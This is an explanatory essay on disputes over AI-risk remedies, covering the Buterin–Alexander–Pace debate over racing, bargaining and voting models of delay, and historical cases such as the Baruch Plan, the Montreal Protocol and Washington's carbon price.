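Buterin objects to racing to build AI more because of fairness than because of the odds. He grew up admiring Alexander's essays and takes from them the rule that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. One essay distinguishes weapons that work equally well for good and bad people, such as violence, from those that work better for good people, such as honest argument. Buterin thinks racing is the first kind, since it works just as well for a company with bad aims.

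Buterin compares Plan C with a post by an American technology entrepreneur who openly wants the United States to dominate. He says Alexander's version is much more thoughtful but amounts to the same thing in practice. In his view, both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys" and that the good guys should therefore go faster. He blames a change in the AI community around San Francisco, which he thinks used to look for solutions acceptable to a large part of humanity and now looks for ones that suit a small coalition.

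The objection is strongest when several companies each believe they are the careful one. If they all follow Plan C, each speeds up to stay ahead of the others, which creates the race they all feared. Plan C avoids this only if the companies can recognise one another as careful and agree to pause in time.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says his first choice is a pause that everyone joins, including governments, and his second is a pause among the careful companies. He accepts that bargaining might fail, but he rejects the idea that people should then press the better side to surrender. He gives three analogies. He thinks war is evil, but he would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like a world without nuclear weapons, but would not want a country to give up its own while its enemies kept theirs. He also dislikes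 both American parties' dishonesty and still supports the Democrats as the lesser evil.

Ben Pace, who writes on the website LessWrong, answers with analogies of his own. In one, drug cartels plan to overthrow the Mexican government, and some citizens arm themselves to do it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. In another, one country secretly builds enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction, and a third country races to build its own to make the threat first. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the first group should reward the second or punish it as well. In his last example, a safety company decides to build a doomsday device because it considers its staff more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety than a rival's. He asks whether an employee should stay or quit and condemn both companies.

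Each set of analogies assumes an answer to the question in dispute. A Ukrainian soldier who fights well does not increase the risk that everyone on Earth will die, so Alexander's example fits only if a careful company would probably make its AI safe, while Pace's example of the doomsday device fits only if the company would probably fail. The examples about Mexico and nuclear weapons also include a government that has already stopped the first threat and can punish the second. Alexander worries that no one has that power over AI, and that if the careful company quits, its rivals will build the AI anyway.

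## How disagreement over remedies can delay action

People with different beliefs about alignment, rivals and power may still think that almost any remedy is better than none, which gives them good reason to settle on one. Simple models of bargaining and voting suggest several ways their disagreement could nevertheless stop them from acting, though in some of these models disagreement alone does surprisingly little harm.

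### A treaty or audits?

Suppose that one group of campaigners wants a treaty, another wants audits, and governments will act only if both groups back the same measure. The table scores each result by how good each group thinks it is, with the treaty supporters' score first:

| | Audit supporters back a treaty | Audit supporters back audits |
|---|---|---|
| **Treaty supporters back a treaty** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
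| **Treaty supporters back audits** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both groups know all these scores, so each knows that the other also considers inaction the worst result. Unlike the people in Yudkowsky's fire-alarm argument, then, neither group is hiding its worry.

If both groups expect a treaty, neither gains by switching, because audit supporters get 2 by going along and 0 by refusing. The same is true if both expect audits. Game theorists call each of these outcomes an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither group can do better by changing only its own choice. But the groups may not know which equilibrium to expect.

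The game has another equilibrium, in which neither group can predict the other and each in effect chooses at random. Treaty supporters will do this only if both choices give them the same average score. If *q* is the chance that audit supporters back the treaty, then

3q = 2(1 − q)

so *q* is 2/5. By the same reasoning, treaty supporters back audits with a probability of 2/5. The groups agree on a treaty 24% of the time (3/5 × 2/5) and on audits another 24%. They miss each other the remaining 52% of the time, mostly because both insist on their own remedy. Each group expects an average score of 3 × 2/5 = 1.2, which is less than the 2 it would get from an agreement on the other's remedy.

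Little of this failure comes from the groups' different preferences. If both groups scored a treaty and audits at 2.5 each and chose between them at random, they would still pick different remedies half the time. Their different preferences raise that rate by only two percentage points.

The preferences matter more once the groups talk. Groups that didn't mind which remedy they got could quickly agree on one. Groups with favourites each want the other to give way, and each has a reason to commit publicly to its own remedy first, since the other would then do best to follow. If both commit, they get nothing. Choosing by coin toss would give each group 2.5 on average, more than twice what it gets by guessing, but in politics the losing group can usually reopen the question.

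The political scientist Stephen Krasner describes both kinds of problem in his history of telecommunications, *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). Before the 1970s, states divided up the radio spectrum with little conflict because they mainly wanted to avoid results that were bad for everyone. New technologies later changed which states had power and what they wanted. States still agreed on what to avoid but preferred different outcomes, and relative bargaining power mostly decided the result. In radio broadcasting, where power was very unequal and states disagreed about basic principles, they never agreed on common rules, and the stronger states did as they pleased.

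The game exaggerates the problem for AI in one respect, because many remedies are compatible. A government can require audits at home while its diplomats negotiate a treaty. The scores of zero fit better when people have to choose one thing, such as the demand in a joint statement or the one AI bill that a legislature has time to pass.

### Waiting for the other side to give in

Campaigners who fail this year can try again next year, which gives them more reason to be stubborn. Suppose the two groups keep trying until they agree, and each year of delay makes any agreement worth 10% less. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each group gives way 16% of the time instead of 40%. They fail to agree in 73% of years and need nearly four attempts on average.

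Economists call a contest of this kind a *war of attrition*. Waiting hurts both sides, but the first to give in lets the other have its way. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1991) uses the idea to explain why governments let deficits and inflation continue after everyone can see that the policy must change. Each social group hopes that another will accept most of the cost. After the First World War, for example, French, German and Italian parties agreed that deficits had to fall but disagreed over whose taxes should rise.

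A simplified version needs only two numbers. Let *c* be what each group loses in every year without action, and *D* how much more it would gain from its own remedy than from conceding. Suppose the other group gives in at a rate of *λ* a year. Waiting a little longer is worth exactly what it costs if

λD = c

so each group must give in at a rate of *c*/*D*. Since either group can end the contest, it ends at a rate of 2*c*/*D*, and the expected delay is

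D/(2c)

The table shows some invented cases:

| Advantage of winning (*D*) | Yearly cost of waiting (*c*) | Expected delay | Chance of no agreement after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 years | 8% |
| 10 | 1 | 5 years | 37% |
| 10 | 2 | 2.5 years | 14% |
| 20 | 2 | 5 years | 37% |

On average, the two groups together lose as much from the delay as the winner gains. Each has an even chance of winning *D*, so it expects to gain *D*/2, but it also expects to lose *c* × *D*/(2*c*) = *D*/2 while it waits. Waiting is still reasonable for each group, because giving in at once would leave it no better off if the other is prepared to wait.

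The formula also shows why greater fear may not lead to faster action. If people come to think AI is more dangerous, each year of inaction seems worse to them, which by itself shortens the delay. But they may also care more about getting the right remedy. Someone who thinks audits would leave a 30% risk of extinction will fight harder for a treaty than someone who puts that risk at 3%. If *c* and *D* both double, the expected delay stays the same. In the 1989 working paper behind their article, Alesina and Drazen made a similar point about public debt. As the debt grows, waiting becomes more costly, but so does being the group that pays, and in their basic model the two effects cancel out.

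The formula assumes that neither group gives way at the start, so it is not a forecast. The same game has equilibria in which one group concedes immediately because everyone expects it to. In Alesina and Drazen's full model, delay arises instead because no group knows how much waiting hurts the others. The groups that suffer most give in first. As time passes without a concession, each group learns that waiting hurts its rival less than it might have, until one group expects further waiting to do it more harm than good. If everyone knew from the start who suffered most, that group would concede at once.

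This gives an advantage to anyone who can wait comfortably. A campaigner who thinks that every year of the AI race might be the last has a lot to lose by waiting. A company that earns billions while legislators argue may gain by waiting, in which case it never needs to give in. The company may sincerely prefer some remedy to none in the long run, but then the main obstacle to action is the profit from delay, not the disagreement over remedies.

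In Alesina and Drazen's model, delay disappears if the groups share the burden equally, because no group gains by making another concede. A mandatory waiting period for every frontier company comes closer to equal sharing than a rule that mainly restricts developers of open models. But a wait still hurts a company about to overtake its rivals more than one that is falling behind.

A proposal that once failed can also succeed later simply because time has passed. Alesina and Drazen point out that the programmes that finally ended inflation often looked much like earlier ones that had failed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but accepted some of its disclosure rules a year later in SB 53, though the new bill's narrower scope explains this at least as well as the passage of time does.

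### Why a lasting deal may take longer

If the parties might cheat, they have to enforce a remedy as well as agree on one. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models both problems together. Two states first hold out over which of two deals to adopt, and the deal they choose then works only if neither breaks it. A deal is easier to enforce if the states care a lot about the future, can detect cheating quickly, would gain little from it and would suffer if cooperation collapsed.

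Fearon shows that caring more about the future can make agreement slower, although political scientists had generally thought that it makes cooperation easier. A state that expects a deal to last would gain a little every year from having its preferred version, so the more it values those future years, the more reason it has to hold out. If getting its preferred version is worth 1 a year and the state discounts the future by 10% a year, the total advantage, *D*, is 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10. At 5%, *D* is 20, and the expected delay doubles.

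In Fearon's example, each state's preferred deal is 20% better for it than the other deal. With a discount rate of 10%, the states agree within a year about 63% of the time, even in the equilibrium with the longest delay. If they care more about the future and the rate is 5%, the same formula gives a 39% chance. Fearon stresses that most such disputes need not end in long stalemates, and that caring about the future makes stalemates more likely but not inevitable.

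Small differences in toughness can matter a great deal when they are hidden. In another version of the model, each state loses somewhere from 1 to 2 units a year by waiting, and it knows its own loss but not the other's. With a discount rate of 10%, if its rival doesn't give in first, a state that loses 1.5 a year gives in after about four years, while a state that loses 1.2 waits about eleven.

For AI, this suggests that people may agree sooner on a temporary measure than on a permanent one. Someone who dislikes a licensing law can more easily accept it for two years than forever. In this respect, the draft treaty with no end date is harder to agree on than a slowdown that ends on a set date. However, members have less reason to comply with a deal that is about to expire, because they have little future cooperation to lose. Fixed review dates could therefore help governments sign an agreement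 while making it harder to enforce.

Better inspection might also make governments more stubborn about the terms of a treaty. Fearon points out that states have no reason to bargain hard over deals they don't expect anyone to keep, and may simply sign something vague. The terms will begin to matter if engineers learn to check reliably how every large data centre uses its chips. But if only one of the two deals can be enforced, the dispute ends at once in Fearon's model, because nobody gains by holding out for the other.

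Expecting rapid AI progress could either speed up or delay agreement on remedies. Fearon finds that states agree sooner when the benefits of cooperation will last only a short time. If a remedy matters only until someone builds superintelligence, and people expect that within a few years, they have little to gain by spending those years arguing. But a remedy that determines who controls superintelligence could affect everything afterwards, which would give people a reason to hold out for the one they prefer.

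In Fearon's model, states can choose only between two deals, but real negotiators can usually offer something in between. In models that allow such offers, the sides typically agree immediately when they know each other's position, though they can still hold out when they keep their limits secret. Stalemates should therefore be less common over remedies that people can divide, such as a waiting period, which can last 14, 60 or 90 days. The publication of a model's weights is harder to divide, which is one reason to expect longer disputes over openness than over pacing.

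### Voting on three remedies

Legislators often have to choose among more than two remedies. Imagine three equally large groups that must choose by majority vote between a treaty, licences and a law protecting open weights. They rank the options as follows:

| Rank | Treaty supporters | Licence supporters | Open-weights supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Treaty | Licences | Open weights |
| Second | Licences | Open weights | Treaty |
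| Third | Open weights | Treaty | Licences |
| Last | Inaction | Inaction | Inaction |

These rankings are plausible. Licence supporters might fear a treaty's global enforcers more than they fear open models. Open-weights supporters might prefer a halt to licences, because under a halt nobody has the most powerful AI, while licences would leave it with a few companies.

Two of the three groups prefer a treaty to licences, two prefer licences to open weights, and two prefer open weights to a treaty. Whatever the legislature chooses, a majority would prefer another option. Political scientists call this a *voting cycle*, and it seems likely to keep the legislature from acting.

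But every group ranks inaction last, so each of the three remedies beats it unanimously. If the legislature votes on the remedies in pairs and then puts the winner against inaction, some remedy will pass. With these rankings, the remedy that enters last always wins. For example, if legislators first compare a treaty with licences, the treaty wins and then loses to open weights. Whoever sets the order therefore has a lot of power. The groups may waste time fighting over the order or reopening old votes, but the cycle itself doesn't stop a remedy from passing.

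Inaction does better if people prefer it to a rival's remedy. The next table keeps each group's order of remedies and moves only inaction:

| Where every group ranks inaction | Result of a majority vote | Remedies that survive if every group has a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Last | Each remedy beats inaction 3–0 | All three |
| Third, above one remedy | Each remedy beats inaction 2–1 | None |
| Second, above two remedies | Inaction beats each remedy 2–1 | None |

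A few people who would rather have no remedy than a rival's cannot stop a majority unless they can block a law on their own. Action also stalls if, for every remedy, a majority would rather have nothing. Someone can fully accept that AI is dangerous and still prefer inaction to a remedy they think would make matters worse. Many people in the disputes over a treaty, open weights and unilateral stops hold this kind of view.

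In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a *veto player* as anyone whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The American president is one, though two-thirds majorities in both houses of Congress can override a presidential veto. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis argues that large policy changes become harder as the number of veto players grows or their aims move further apart.

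Suppose measures are rated for strictness from 0 (inaction) to 10 (a complete halt), and three veto players would ideally choose 3, 6 and 9. Each prefers whichever option is closest to its ideal. The mildest player prefers anything between 0 and 6 to inaction, and the others would accept even stricter measures, so all three can agree on anything up to 6. A fourth veto player whose ideal is 1 would block anything above 2.

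In this example, all four want some action, and their disagreement produces a weak law rather than a stalemate. That resembles the path from SB 1047 to the narrower SB 53. A complete stalemate requires either a veto player who wants no action or remedies that differ in ways a single scale cannot capture, as when one player fears open weights and another fears closed ones.

A measure might fail even if every veto player prefers it to inaction. *Veto players in presidential regimes* explains that researchers often assume such a proposal will meet no resistance. But in a war of attrition, a player can block an acceptable measure in the hope of getting a better one. Vetoes make this strategy easier because each player can prolong the contest alone.

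### Agreeing for different reasons

People sometimes avoid these problems by finding a measure they all support for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an *incompletely theorized agreement*. Judges can agree on the result of a case without sharing a theory of justice, and governments adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without agreeing on where rights come from.

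Stix and Maas applied the idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They worried about a split between researchers who emphasised present harms and those who emphasised long-term dangers. They argued that policymakers would start to treat a divided field as a set of competing interest groups, and that the time in which researchers could easily influence policy was running out. They therefore proposed setting a disagreement aside when it is unlikely to be resolved soon and the practical problem is urgent.

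Disinformation is one of Stix and Maas's examples. Someone worried about the next election and someone worried about the distant future can both want a society that is able to tell truth from lies. Stix and Maas also suggest cooperation on military AI and on norms for publishing research that people could misuse.

People who disagree about remedies face a harder problem than Stix and Maas's two groups, who could want the same policy despite having different reasons for concern. Supporters of a halt and supporters of careful companies often share the same reason but want opposite policies, so agreeing to set theory aside would not settle whether a company should continue its next training run.

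People who disagree about remedies can still agree on smaller measures that all their plans need. If a law makes companies report dangerous incidents, supporters of a halt can use the reports as evidence for their case, regulators can learn which precautions fail, and careful companies can avoid repeating others' mistakes. In the coordination game, suppose both groups value such a law at only 1.5. Both would prefer either a treaty or audits, but the law is better than the 1.2 they expect if each guesses what the other will do.

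Stix and Maas describe three weaknesses of these agreements. An agreement may suddenly break down because the parties never worked out where their views diverge. Adopting one policy early may end a discussion that would have led everyone to prefer a better one. And the parties may agree only on vague words, such as a duty to develop AI responsibly, which conceal the dispute without producing any action. To avoid this last problem, they recommend tying the agreement to a concrete policy.

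The second weakness is the most serious for people who want a halt, because incident reporting could reduce the pressure for a treaty by making voters feel that someone is dealing with AI. But the reports might equally frighten people into supporting a treaty. A supporter of a halt should accept incident reporting if it is likely to increase the pressure for a treaty more than it reduces it, or if a treaty is unlikely anyway.

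### What experts already support

Experts agree on a fairly long list of such measures, at least in general terms. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 specialists what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. About half of those who replied worked at AI companies, and most of the others worked at universities, think tanks and non-profits.

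On average, 85.2% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed that companies should adopt each of the survey's 50 practices, and 4.6% disagreed. Agreement reached 98% for assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, having outsiders audit models, restricting how people use them, and *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

The respondents also supported pausing development if a company detects dangerous capabilities, which is close to a conditional halt. The average score was 1.6 on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Company employees averaged 1.4, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, but in such a small sample the difference could be chance.

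They were least keen on measures that would involve a company's rivals or hold back its best models:

| What companies should do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Register large training runs with a government | 1.1 |
| Let other companies examine their work | 0.7 |
| Avoid releasing models far more capable than existing ones | 0.6 |
| Tell other companies before releasing powerful models | 0.4 |

Even these scores are positive, so on average the respondents favoured all 50 practices on the list, which in the voting model means they ranked each one above inaction. This is good evidence that people who study the danger can agree on some things.

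However, Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents to choose between practices, so the results do not show how strongly anyone would insist on the one they preferred. They suspect that abstract wording raised the level of agreement. Supporting a pause when a model is dangerous is much easier than agreeing on which test result should trigger the pause and who should decide when it ends. The statements also concerned what companies should do, not what the law should require.

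The sample limits the findings too. Schuett and colleagues chose experts partly by reputation and availability, and they accept that they probably favoured people they already knew. The survey is also more than three years old. Saeri and colleagues ran a newer survey, but they did not ask about particular precautions, so it does not update these results.

### Do radicals help moderates?

Open disagreement may sometimes help a cause. If some campaigners demand a complete halt, a law requiring audits may look reasonable by comparison. Sociologists call this a *positive radical flank effect*. The effect can also be negative, if the public comes to see the whole movement as extreme.

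*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested the idea in two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group that aimed either to improve conditions on farms or to end all human use of animals. Its members either marched peacefully or used radical tactics, such as blocking traffic, pouring blood on meat trucks and in some cases advocating violence. Every participant then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it. The second experiment used climate groups.

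Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them but slightly increased support for the moderate one:

| Average support for the moderate group | After reading about peaceful tactics | After reading about radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights experiment | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate experiment | 69.3 | 73.2 |

The experiments used different scales, but each increase is small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation, a common measure of how widely answers vary. The effect seems to arise because the moderate group's tactics look milder by contrast.

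The first group's aims mattered much less. In the animal rights experiment, a radical aim had no clear effect on support for the moderates. This weakens the comparison with AI, because supporters of a halt differ from supporters of audits mainly in what they ask for, and have campaigned mostly through letters, books and public resignations. If AI resembles animal rights, merely demanding a halt may do little to make audits more popular.

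Simpson and colleagues also note that their design may favour a positive effect, since participants read about the two groups one after the other. With more time in between, dislike of the radicals might lower people's opinion of the whole movement. The experiments also measured only attitudes, not whether any law passed.

Evidence from real protests is less encouraging. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* analyses 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 readers' comments about the moderate group Fridays for Future and the more radical Last Generation. When coverage of Last Generation's protests increased, support for Fridays for Future rose in news articles and in comments on left-leaning sites but fell in comments on right-leaning sites. None of these changes lasted. For a movement that needs votes from both parties, losses on one side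 might therefore offset gains on the other.

Radicals could also help moderates by changing what opponents expect to happen if negotiations fail. A company that thinks it can block audits and keep working as before has little reason to concede. If it believes that the next accident could lead to a ban, delay becomes riskier and it has more reason to accept audits. This would work only if the company also believed that accepting audits now would make a ban less likely later. Neither experiment tested this effect.

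## Three past cases of an accepted danger and a disputed remedy

In the bargaining models, people who disagree about remedies usually settle on one eventually, unless someone with a veto would rather have no remedy. Three real disputes turned out differently from one another. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how to control atomic energy. Governments signed a treaty on the ozone layer, then took two years to agree to limit chemicals. Voters in Washington State rejected carbon pricing twice before the legislature enacted it.

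### Atomic energy, 1945 to 1946

Three months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union joined them in December 1945 in proposing a United Nations commission. In January 1946 the General Assembly asked this commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons from national arsenals, and of protecting countries that kept the rules "by way of inspection and other means". The governments therefore agreed on the danger and, on paper, on much of the remedy, but not on which step should come first or who would punish a country that broke the rules.

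The American plan began with a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied the plan's main idea. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which the State Department released in March 1946, the board proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or run every dangerous activity, from uranium supplies to the plants that made bomb fuel. Any such plant outside the authority's control would be a warning, so inspectors would not have to guess why a country was running it. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, reports the board's estimate that a country that seized the authority's plants would need about a year to build a threatening number of bombs. Other countries could use that year to respond.

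The board set no date for the United States to give up its bombs, reasoning that the timetable might determine whether other countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. The board also said nothing about punishment. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, this omission was deliberate, to avoid suggesting that the board mistrusted the Soviet Union.

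Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen partly because Congress trusted him, introduced *The Baruch Plan* (1946) in a speech on 14 June. He demanded swift and certain penalties for violators and wanted to stop the five great powers from using their Security Council vetoes to block those penalties. He argued that a country that had prepared in secret might build a bomb in less than a year, so there would be no time for a long debate.

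Lilienthal's board and the government committee above it, which Dean Acheson chaired, had unanimously opposed sanctions as unworkable. Acheson and the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, also thought that removing the veto over punishments, as Baruch wanted, hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

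Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to ban the weapons first:

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Set up international control, beginning with uranium | Sign a treaty banning atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | Dispose of them once the controls work | Destroy them within three months |
| Checking compliance | An authority runs the dangerous plants and inspects the rest | A committee studies possible methods |
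| Punishment | Agreed penalties, with no veto | National laws and Security Council action, with the veto |

Each plan would have left one side exposed for a time. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether other countries were building their own. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium and atomic facilities while the United States still had bombs and could abandon the deal. Wallace complained that Washington was asking the Soviet Union to show its only two cards before Washington decided whether to continue the game. The United States also tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, within weeks of the opening session. At one point the negotiators could not agree on what "destruction" of a bomb meant, because the Americans cared more about who would control the nuclear fuel inside it.

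At the end of December 1946 the commission approved a report based largely on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote did not settle the dispute, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own atomic bomb.

### Could better terms have saved the atomic talks?

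The negotiators may have missed some chances. Wu finds that American officials designed a system to be effective but gave little thought to whether the Soviet Union could accept it. The Soviet position did shift slightly. In November 1946 Stalin agreed to include permanent international inspection, and in 1947 his government suggested that the control body might make some decisions by majority vote. American negotiators could have asked which decisions, and so shifted the debate away from the Security Council veto.

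Soviet documents make these openings look less promising. The historian David Holloway discusses Stalin's cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and his interest in the talks does not mean he wanted them to succeed. The move on inspection came after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. In 1946, a Soviet diplomat had privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its policies without outside interference.

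Other historians put more weight on mutual distrust. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that neither government could accept even a 1% chance that the other would cheat, according to a 2009 review in Times Higher Education of their book *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*. They add that once the public learned about Soviet atomic spies, it would have been political suicide for Truman to support any plan that relied on trusting Moscow.

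Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. One was that inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington could also have shown it what to bomb in the Soviet Union, a problem that almost no wording could have solved. Zaidi and Dafoe also doubt that leaders were as frightened as their declarations implied. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and thought they would win an arms race. Stalin apparently feared neither the bomb's effects nor the race. Agreement about the danger was therefore weaker than the unanimous resolutions suggested.

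The dispute over the veto and the order of steps was real, but it probably did not cause the failure. In the coordination game, both groups prefer either remedy to none. In 1946 each government seems to have preferred no agreement to the other's plan, and Stalin probably preferred no agreement to any plan that would have stopped the Soviet bomb. Some doubt remains, because historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, and Baruch never tested whether Stalin would accept a more generous offer.

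### The ozone layer, 1985 to 1987

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, promising to take "appropriate measures" against such damage and to cooperate on research, but the convention did not limit any chemicals.

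The two main groups at the talks proposed different limits. The Toronto Group, which included the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries, wanted to restrict CFCs in spray cans, as most of its members had already done at home. The European Community wanted to cap the capacity of factories that made CFCs, as it had already done. European factories had so much spare capacity that they could have increased production for years without reaching the cap. Richard Benedick, who later led the American negotiators, observed that each side was backing controls that would require little change at home and a lot from the other side.

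Each side also had a reasonable objection to the other's proposal. A ban on spray cans would do nothing about refrigerators and foam, where growing demand could cancel the reduction. The capacity cap would cover every use but let production rise until it reached the cap. The governments could not choose between the proposals, so they signed the convention without controls and agreed to keep negotiating.

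Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had thinned by about a third since earlier decades. This "ozone hole" alarmed the public, but it explains less of the later agreement than people often assume, because scientists firmly established that CFCs were responsible only after the negotiations had ended. A large international assessment in 1986 was probably more useful in the talks, because it gave governments a shared account of how the gases were building up and what continued growth could do.

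Industry also changed its position. In September 1986 the main lobby for American makers and users of CFCs accepted an international limit on the growth of CFCs. DuPont, the world's largest producer, said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American companies also feared that their government would restrict them while foreign rivals carried on, and a treaty would prevent that. The substitutes were not yet on sale in 1987, but the prospect of them made a treaty easier to accept, and the treaty then gave companies a reason to finish developing them.

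The United States also had an unusually strong reason to act. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the new controls would bring the country benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. If the United States had cut its CFCs alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion for the same cost. A government with estimates like these can accept some risk that others will cheat, but neither Truman nor Stalin thought he could take that risk by giving up atomic weapons.

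The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 used neither side's original proposal. It limited how much of the gases each country produced and how much it consumed, which it defined as:

consumption = production + imports − exports

A country that made 100 tonnes, imported 10 and exported 30 would have a consumption of 80 tonnes. Its government could make the cuts in spray cans, refrigerators or anything else, so nobody had to settle which uses mattered. The negotiators also weighted each gas by how much ozone it destroys. A tonne of CFC-113, a solvent, counted as 0.8 tonnes of CFC-11, and a country could reduce whichever gases were cheapest to replace.

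The two sides could compromise because they were negotiating over a number. The Americans had at first sought eventual cuts of up to 95%, while the Community preferred little more than a freeze. They settled on a freeze at 1986 levels, followed by a cut of 20% and then one of 50% by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries that used little CFC got ten extra years to comply. Members also agreed to restrict trade in the gases with countries that did not join, which made staying out costly.

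Governments would review the controls regularly as new science emerged, so a side that disliked the first deal could hope to change it. At the first review, in 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and they later brought the date forward.

Of the three cases, this one gives the best evidence that a dispute over remedies can delay action. In 1985 each side already had a control it was willing to adopt, but the treaty contained neither. Better design helped end the delay, as did the new science and the prospect of substitutes, which made both sides want an agreement more, so nobody knows whether the same formula would have succeeded in 1985.

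### Washington State's carbon price, 2016 to 2021

Some climate campaigners in Washington State agreed that climate change was dangerous and that the state should put a price on carbon emissions, but disagreed about what to do with the revenue. Initiative 732, which the economist Yoram Bauman championed, would have returned it through a lower sales tax, lower taxes on manufacturers and payments to low-income working households. Bauman hoped conservatives would support a tax that did not enlarge the government.

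A rival coalition of unions, environmental organisations and groups representing people of colour wanted to spend the money on clean energy and on the workers and neighbourhoods that the change would affect most. The state's main union federation opposed the initiative, and the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, declined to support it. Some of the opposition was about the state budget. Officials estimated that over six years the tax cuts would cost about $800 million more than the carbon tax would raise, though supporters disputed that figure.

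| Measure | How it priced carbon | Use of the money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative 732 (2016) | A tax, starting at $15 a tonne | Tax cuts and payments to low-income workers | Lost, 40.8% to 59.2% |
| Initiative 1631 (2018) | A fee, starting at $15 a tonne | Clean energy, forests, water and affected communities | Lost, 43.4% to 56.6% |
| Climate Commitment Act (2021) | Tradable permits, under a limit that falls over time | Mostly climate, clean transport and community projects | Passed by the legislature |

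The split probably lost Initiative 732 some votes, but about one in six no voters would have had to switch for it to pass. The 2018 measure is a rough test of how much unity would have helped, since it would have spent the money much as the unions and environmental groups wanted and had their support. Its share of the vote was less than three percentage points higher. However, its opponents, mainly oil companies, spent about $31 million, roughly twice as much as its supporters and far more than anyone had spent against the earlier initiative. Unity may therefore have added more than three points, but the result gives little reason to think it would have added the nine that Initiative 732 needed.

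Anderson, Marinescu and Shor compared the two votes by precinct in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (2019). Political ideology explained about 90% of the differences between precincts. Conservative areas preferred the 2016 version and liberal areas the 2018 one, so changing how the state would use the money gained some voters and lost others. The researchers attribute most of the opposition in a typical precinct to a dislike of higher energy prices, which both measures would have caused. This suggests that voters' unwillingness to pay for either remedy was a larger obstacle than their disagreement over how to use the money.

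The campaigners never fully settled their differences. Some environmental justice groups opposed the 2021 law because a polluter could buy permits instead of cutting the emissions that people nearby breathed. But Democrats now controlled the governor's office and both houses of the legislature, and they could pass the bill without a public vote. The oil company BP, which had spent heavily against the 2018 fee, supported the permit system. In 2024 opponents of the law put its repeal to a public vote, and about 62% of voters chose to keep it. By then carbon pricing was the status quo, and repeal would have meant giving up projects the permits paid for.

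### When does delay become permanent?

A late agreement is useful only if the remedy still works. Baruch and Gromyko both wanted no country to have atomic weapons, which became far harder to achieve once two rivals had them. Later treaties restricted testing and the spread of the bomb, but the countries that already had it kept it. Two more years of CFC production did lasting damage because the gases stay in the atmosphere for decades, but governments could still ban them. Carbon emissions also do harm while people argue, but a carbon price remains possible.

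By this measure, a treaty to prevent superintelligence resembles the atomic plans more than the ozone treaty, because it would come too late once someone had built an uncontrollable system. Licences and incident reports could still be useful after several years of argument, if no one had built such a system by then.

The chance of a late agreement also depends on who can block it. Washington's legislators could pass a law over the objections of campaigners who wanted a different one. The ozone negotiators could not force any country to join, but they could make staying out expensive. In 1946, nobody could overrule or safely coerce the Soviet Union, so a vote of ten to none had no effect.

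Three cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. Suppose the outcome depends on only four yes-or-no questions: whether the remedy can wait, whether everyone with a veto wants some action, whether a cheap substitute exists, and whether members can punish a country that stays out. The answers can combine in 16 ways, and three cases cover at most three of them. The cases also differ in many other ways, including the number of parties and whether those parties were states or voters.

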